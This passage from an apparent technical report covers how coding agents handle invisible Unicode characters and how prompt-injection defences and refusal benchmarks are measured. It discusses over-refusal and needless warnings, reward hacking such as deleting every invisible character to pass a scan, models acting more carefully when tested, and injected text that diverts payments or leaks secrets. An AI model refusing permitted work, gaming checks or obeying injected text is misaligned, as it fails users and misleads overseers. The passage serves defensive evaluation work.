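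Training on these tasks may help only with similar ones. The score for avoiding needless refusals rose from 79% to 100% on tasks like those in training, but fell from 91% to 90% on TensorTrust, a separate test. Practice with harmless passwords therefore probably won't teach a model to preserve the invisible characters used in Persian spelling.

Recent system cards also show how hard it is to refuse malicious requests without refusing harmless ones. In Anthropic's security-related tests of Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but according to Anthropic it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. OpenAI reports, however, that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both counts.

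For hidden characters, needless warnings are likely to be a more common problem than needless refusals. The best published work on this concerns OpenAI's automated code reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, trained it to make fewer but more reliable comments. They judge the value of a comment this way:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

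In the 2021 GitHub search for hidden characters, 1.2% of matches resembled Trojan Source. If an agent flagged every match, the benefit of a real finding would have to exceed about 83 times the effort of checking a warning, plus 82 times the harm of a false alarm, for the warnings to be worthwhile. An agent can increase the share of its warnings that are real by reading the surrounding code before it warns anyone.

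Human evaluators found the trained reviewer's comments less likely to be wrong or unimportant. In everyday use, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. The reviewer also misses some real problems, a tradeoff Trębacz and colleagues accept because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms.

### Keeping edits small

Research on oversized edits supports the preserve response. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted bugs in the solutions to 400 programming problems, so they knew the smallest correct fix for each. Even strong models such as GPT-5.5 often rewrote more than necessary. Training on examples of good fixes worked poorly on new kinds of bug. Reinforcement learning carried over to them better and did the least damage to the model's other abilities.

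*CROCODIL* (2026) uses a reward that multiplies two scores, one for keeping the edit small and one for whether the edited code works. This should discourage a model from retyping a whole file, which is one way characters get lost. It would probably do little to protect a single character, because deleting one zero-width non-joiner from a long function is a tiny edit and the tests would usually still pass.

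### Why these characters are hard to train on

**Tokens.** A tokenizer may split one invisible character into several tokens. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that several models' tokenizers split more than 90% of the 256 variation selectors into four tokens each. At that rate, the string of 6,492 selectors in GlassWorm would be about 26,000 tokens. A model can in principle learn to recognise these groups of tokens, because each selector always produces the same group.

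Merging is worse, because no amount of training can teach a model to see a difference that its tokenizer has removed.

Few files in the 2021 search resembled Trojan Source, so training would depend heavily on artificial examples, and a model can learn the wrong lesson from them. SecAlign's model learned the position of the attack, and the models that Zhu and colleagues trained on examples of good fixes learned particular kinds of bug. If the training data contained invisible characters only in attacks, a model might treat every invisible character as an attack.

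**Rewards for warnings.** *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes models that review code. Human raters scored the reviews partly on whether they found a planted bug, and long reviews that covered many points typically scored higher on this measure. A model rewarded for each suspicious character it catches could similarly score well by reporting every unusual character in the file. A penalty for false alarms reduces this incentive, but the person or program scoring the model must know which characters are harmless.

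If a model is rewarded when a scan finds no invisible characters, it can most easily earn the reward by deleting them all, including those needed in Persian words and emoji. Zhuo and colleagues found that some models can answer correctly despite many invisible characters, so those models could earn a reward for correct answers without mentioning the characters.

### Training compared with fixed checks

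A fixed check is ordinary code in the agent's software that applies the same rule every time. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic argues that training, system prompts and classifiers can influence a model's behaviour but can't guarantee it, so it relies on fixed limits to what an agent can access. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) argues for scanning the raw text, because a safety check that runs after tokenization starts "too late".

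| Task | Fixed check | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Find invisible characters | Finds every character on its list | Depends on the tokens the model receives |
| Preserve characters during an edit | Can reject any change the user didn't request | Can make unnecessary changes less common |
| Judge whether a Cyrillic letter is deliberate | Can apply only general rules, such as one about mixed scripts | Can help the model weigh the language, the task and the user's words |
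| Explain the effect | Reports the code point and location | Can help the model explain that a loop clears only the diagonal |
| Resist instructions in visible text | A character scan misses them | Reduces obedience but doesn't end it |
| Stop disguised code from running | Blocks it whenever the rule matches | Makes the model more likely to decline |

*Unvalidated Trust* recommends banning invisible characters in high-risk places unless they are written as escapes. A fixed check could easily enforce this rule, but it would also reject a command containing a Persian file name whose correct spelling includes an invisible character. A trained model could recognise the name as harmless, though it might also let a real attack through.

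No published test seems to combine training with a character scan, but some combine it with other safeguards. In one scenario, the strongest attack on Gemini 2.5 succeeded 94.6% of the time when training was the only defence. When Shi and colleagues added a written warning to the prompt, the rate fell to 6.2%. With the same warning, the rate for the older Gemini 2.0 was 10.8%. However, Guo and colleagues found that some extra safeguards made their trained model both less capable and easier to attack.

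A scan can also make up for what the tokenizer hides, if it reports its findings to the model in plain ASCII.

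## Measuring the behaviour, including false alarms

A developer has to measure several things to find out whether training or a fixed check has worked, because an agent can do well on one and badly on the others. For example, an agent that refuses to open any file with a hidden character will never obey hidden text, but it is useless to a team that writes in Persian.

### Five outcomes

In the section on editing, a user asks for a full stop after a Persian message in a three-line program. The same program can illustrate the five outcomes that matter, because the message needs its non-joiner but the non-joiner in "Version" is stray.

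| Outcome | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the character | The agent finds the non-joiner in "Version" | It never finds the fault |
| Choosing the right response | It flags the fault and lets the user decide | It deletes the character without asking |
| Leaving other bytes unchanged | The file gains one full stop and nothing else changes | It retypes the Persian word and loses the non-joiner |
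| Finishing the task | The message ends with a full stop | It reports the fault and stops |
| Staying quiet about harmless text | It doesn't mention the non-joiner in the Persian word | It warns about both non-joiners |

An agent has to notice a character before it can respond to it, but otherwise success on one outcome says little about the rest.

An agent can also score well on safety because it fails to act. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 never carried out an attacker's instructions under the default prompt. But it often put off payments when the user's request left out details, which accounted for some of its apparent safety. The researchers therefore told it that it had enough information to act and shouldn't ask for clarification.

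They also used a strict count, which includes only attacks that fully achieve their goal, and a relaxed count, which adds cases where the agent tries to carry out the attack but fails. An agent that tries to send a password to a stranger but gets the address wrong looks safe under the strict count.

### AgentDojo and its successors

Several benchmarks for prompt injection measure both whether the agent obeys the attacker and whether it completes the user's task. The best known, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. It includes 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a set of attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases. Ordinary code then checks the agent's answer and what changed in the environment.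 A language model might be a worse judge, because the injected text could fool it too.

AgentDojo reports three scores:

- the share of user tasks that the agent finishes when there is no attack
- the share of test cases in which it finishes the user's task despite an attack, without harmful side effects
- the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met

In 2024, no model finished more than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, possibly because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried it. Those results are out of date, but researchers still use the benchmark. *SecOPD* (2026) used a version with 949 test cases and notes that one run can count both as finished work and as a successful attack.

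The score for finished work can be low even when the agent resists the attack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives an example in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injected text has replaced the contents of the bill, so the agent can't finish the task. In the same tests, an injection detector cut the share of tasks that GPT-4o finished under attack from about 61% to 32%, while repeating the user's request raised it to about 70%.

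Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo also makes overcautious defences look better than they are. AgentDojo's documents and web pages rarely contain helpful instructions, so a defence can ignore every instruction in them and lose very little. Their own benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks and 560 test cases that involve shopping, managing GitHub repositories and everyday errands. Every task includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying.

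The table shows some of their results for GPT-4o.

| Defence | Tasks finished, no attack | Tasks finished, under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2, a filter | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| ProtectAI, a filter | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| DRIFT, which limits actions but can revise its plan | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
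| CaMeL, which fixes the plan in advance | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but finished none of the tasks, so it looks like the best choice only if you read the last column alone. ProtectAI also failed, but because it couldn't tell helpful instructions from malicious ones. A character checker that treats every non-joiner as an attack makes the same kind of mistake. When PromptGuard2 detects an injection, it discards the tool's entire output, including any information the task needs. A checker that discarded a whole file because of one hidden character would have the same problem.

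Training worked better than most of the added defences. Meta-SecAlign, the model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text, finished 55% of the tasks when there was no attack. But it followed the attacker's instructions in 9.0% of attacks, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo.

Li and colleagues chose GPT-4o partly because it is an old model. They think newer families such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 were probably trained on the standard attack that both benchmarks use. If so, a newer model's low score may only show that it recognises the wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that fixed tests often overstate how well a defence works against an attacker who adapts.

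Tests of hidden characters could have this problem too, because the Trojan Source demonstration programs are public and a model may have seen them in training. Separately, a model might realise it is being tested and behave more carefully than usual, and a low attack rate can't rule that out.

Results also depend on where the test puts the malicious text. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested 13 models on AgentDojo's tasks, putting identical text either in a tool's output or in the tool's description. In 35 of the 78 pairs of models, the model that looked safer in one test looked less safe in the other. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed 8.8% of the attacks in tool outputs and 74.6% of those in descriptions. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%.

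An agent expects instructions in tool descriptions and in rules files such as AGENTS.md. A test that hides text only in source files may therefore reveal little about how the agent treats hidden text in AGENTS.md.

None of these scores shows whether the agent told the user about the attack. AgentDyn instructs agents not to ask for confirmation, because many stopped to ask and so didn't finish. This is sensible for measuring completed work, but it means an agent gets no credit for asking before it does something risky.

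### Alerts in poisoned repositories

A benchmark called CIPR, described in *Beyond the Payload*, does count warnings, and its tasks are closer to a coding agent's normal work. The researchers planted malicious code in 20 real GitHub projects written in Python, JavaScript, C or Java, then asked an agent to install the project, run its tests, fix a bug or add a feature. The malicious code tried to send a secret to a dummy server, which recorded whether the secret arrived. GPT-4o then read the agent's log and judged whether the agent had raised an alert.

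The main experiment consisted of 1,920 runs of OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4. The attack succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the task was to run the tests and in 8.6% when it was to fix a bug. In a comparison of two tasks, agents raised an alert in 30.9% of runs while installing a project and in 8.2% while running its tests. They usually read the malicious file in both cases, so the difference seems to come from how they treated it. They inspected it during installation but took it for part of the test setup when running tests.

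Adding security rules to the agent's instructions produced more alerts but didn't clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the alert came after the code had run. A test that measured only alerts would have made the rules look more effective than they were.

Very short requests lowered the attack rate from 24.2% to 19.4%, but not because the agents were more careful. In one firmware project, the agent given a short request made 37 tool calls instead of 52 and stopped before it reached the malicious code.

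CIPR counts warning the user and refusing to run the code as the same success, so it doesn't measure whether the agent chose the right response. In one run, the agent removed a suspicious block from a build file, and this also counted as a success even though it changed the evidence. Every run in the main experiment contained an attack, so an agent that raised an alert about every project would get a perfect alert score. The malicious code was also visible, so the results don't show whether an agent would notice a hidden character.

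### Tests of needless refusal

Other benchmarks consist of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a program. The best-known sets are XSTest, with 250 handwritten safe prompts, and OR-Bench, with 80,000 prompts in ten categories. According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), XSTest identified reactions to particular words as a main cause of needless refusals. An agent that reacts to a code point without considering the surrounding text makes a similar mistake.

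*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models on several such sets in August 2026. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed.

| Test | Harmless prompts | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4% | 2.8% |
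| PHTest | 2,027 | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2% | 32.8% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2% | 45.2% |

XSTest is now too easy to reveal differences between these models, but FalseReject still reveals them. A developer who tested only on XSTest might conclude that needless refusal was no longer a problem.

The table counts only refusals the models wrote themselves. On OR-Bench-Hard, Opus 5 refused 6.2% of the prompts, but a separate classifier blocked another 17.4% before the model had finished answering. The classifier therefore caused almost three quarters of the refusals a user would see. If a coding agent's software blocks or strips text before the model receives it, a test has to count the software's mistakes as well as the model's.

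The scoring method can also mislead. Some tests detect refusals by looking for typical opening phrases. Across all the prompts in Jordan's study, including harmful ones, this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, but the judges found only 20.9%. The model often began with a refusal phrase and then answered anyway. The method missed some of Opus 5's refusals because they were conversational, giving a rate of 7.0% when the judges found 11.5%. Counting a coding agent's warnings by searching for words such as "suspicious" could similarly produce a count that is too high or too low.

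Refusal tests don't measure needless warnings. Jordan's judges counted a reply as full compliance if it provided what the user wanted, even if it added caveats. An agent that edited a Persian file correctly but warned about each of its thousand non-joiners would count as fully compliant.

### What these tests leave out

| Test | Noticing | Right response | Other bytes unchanged | Finishing | Staying quiet |
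|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | No | Only whether the agent obeys | No | Yes | No |
| AgentDyn | No | Only whether the agent obeys | No | Yes | Partly, through helpful instructions |
| CIPR | Yes, for visible code | Counts warnings and refusals together | No | Yes | No |
| XSTest, OR-Bench and similar sets | No | Only whether the model refuses | No | Only whether it answers | Refusals, but not warnings |

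The studies that did use hidden characters cover even less. Wen and colleagues asked only one yes-or-no question about each program, and *Reverse CAPTCHA* measured whether a model followed hidden text but not whether it reported the text.

No test in the table checks whether the rest of a file stayed the same. Zhu, Lim and Kan's study of oversized edits comes closer, but it measured how much a model rewrote, so losing a single zero-width non-joiner would barely affect the result.

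These benchmarks also don't check what happens to Persian, Hebrew or Hindi text when an agent edits the code around it. The four languages CIPR covers are all programming languages. So a high score on any of these tests isn't evidence that an agent can safely edit a translation file.

### How many alarms would be correct

A checker can catch nearly every attack and still raise mostly false alarms, because harmless files greatly outnumber hostile ones. In a hypothetical example, a checker scans 100,000 files that contain hidden or lookalike characters, and 1.2% of them are hostile. It catches 95% of the hostile files and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. That produces 1,140 correct alarms and 4,940 false ones, so about 81% of the alarms are false.

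1. There are 1,200 hostile files. The checker catches 1,140 and misses 60.
2. There are 98,800 harmless files. The checker wrongly flags 4,940.
3. The total is 6,080 alarms, of which 1,140 are correct. That is about 19%.

In general:

share of alarms that are correct = correct alarms ÷ (correct alarms + false alarms)

Catching every hostile file would raise the share of flagged files that are hostile only to about 20%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to about 70%, even with the same 60 hostile files missed, because the checker would wrongly flag only 494 files.

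The assumed share of hostile files is probably too high because it comes from the 2021 GitHub search, which looked only for unclosed bidi controls. These are more suspicious than the joiners in ordinary Persian text or emoji. The last row of the table shows the results if only 0.1% of the files are hostile.

| Hostile files | False alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
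|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 5% | 1,140 | 4,940 | 19% |
| 1.2% | 0.5% | 1,140 | 494 | 70% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 95 | 500 | 16% |

The same checker can be useful on suspicious contributions from strangers but annoying on a company's own translation files, so a developer who reports only the share of correct alarms should also say what kind of files the test contained.

The share of invisible and lookalike characters that are hostile may also change as models write more text. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2025 the education company Rumi found unusual spaces in long answers from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The spaces looked ordinary, and people took them for a hidden watermark, but OpenAI said they were a side effect of training. If models leave similar characters in code, a checker will find more harmless ones.

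Someone also has to decide which alarms are false, which can depend on the project. For example, a test that ignores a file's purpose could penalise an agent for not flagging Slither's attack samples.

### False alarms by language

The average false alarm rate can be low even if one group of users gets most of the false alarms. Suppose the checker with the 0.5% false alarm rate treats most non-joiners as suspicious. Suppose also that 1% of the harmless files contain Persian text, and that the checker wrongly flags 40% of those.

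| Harmless files | Number | False alarms | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Persian text | 988 | 395 | 40% |
| All others | 97,812 | 99 | 0.1% |
| Total | 98,800 | 494 | 0.5% |

A Persian-speaking programmer would get a false alarm on two in five files and would probably turn the checker off. A developer who looked only at the total would still think the checker was excellent.

A good result for Persian doesn't guarantee one for Hebrew, where a checker is more likely to object to direction marks than to non-joiners.

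Nemecek and colleagues studied watermarks made of invisible and lookalike characters, using the same 1,012 sentences in 40 language varieties. In 22 of the languages, the sentences already contained some of the invisible characters that the watermark would add. These were translated sentences, not source code, so the study can't show how often a code checker would be wrong. But it shows that a test with only English text would miss much of the harmless use of these characters.

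The same users may also get less protection. Nemecek and colleagues note that Unicode's list of lookalikes has few entries for Indic scripts and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. A checker that relies on the list can therefore miss a lookalike in a Hindi variable name that it would catch in an English one. A fair test has to break down missed attacks by language, as well as report false alarms.

The scoring has to work in each language too. OR-Bench's original refusal detector recognises only English phrases. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* collected French and German phrases from the models' own replies instead of translating the English ones. A test of a Persian-speaking agent likewise needs a way to recognise warnings in Persian.

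A small sample can make a checker look fair when it isn't. If a checker flags none of 20 randomly chosen harmless Persian files, its false alarm rate on such files could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 0.5% would require about 600 such files with no false alarms.
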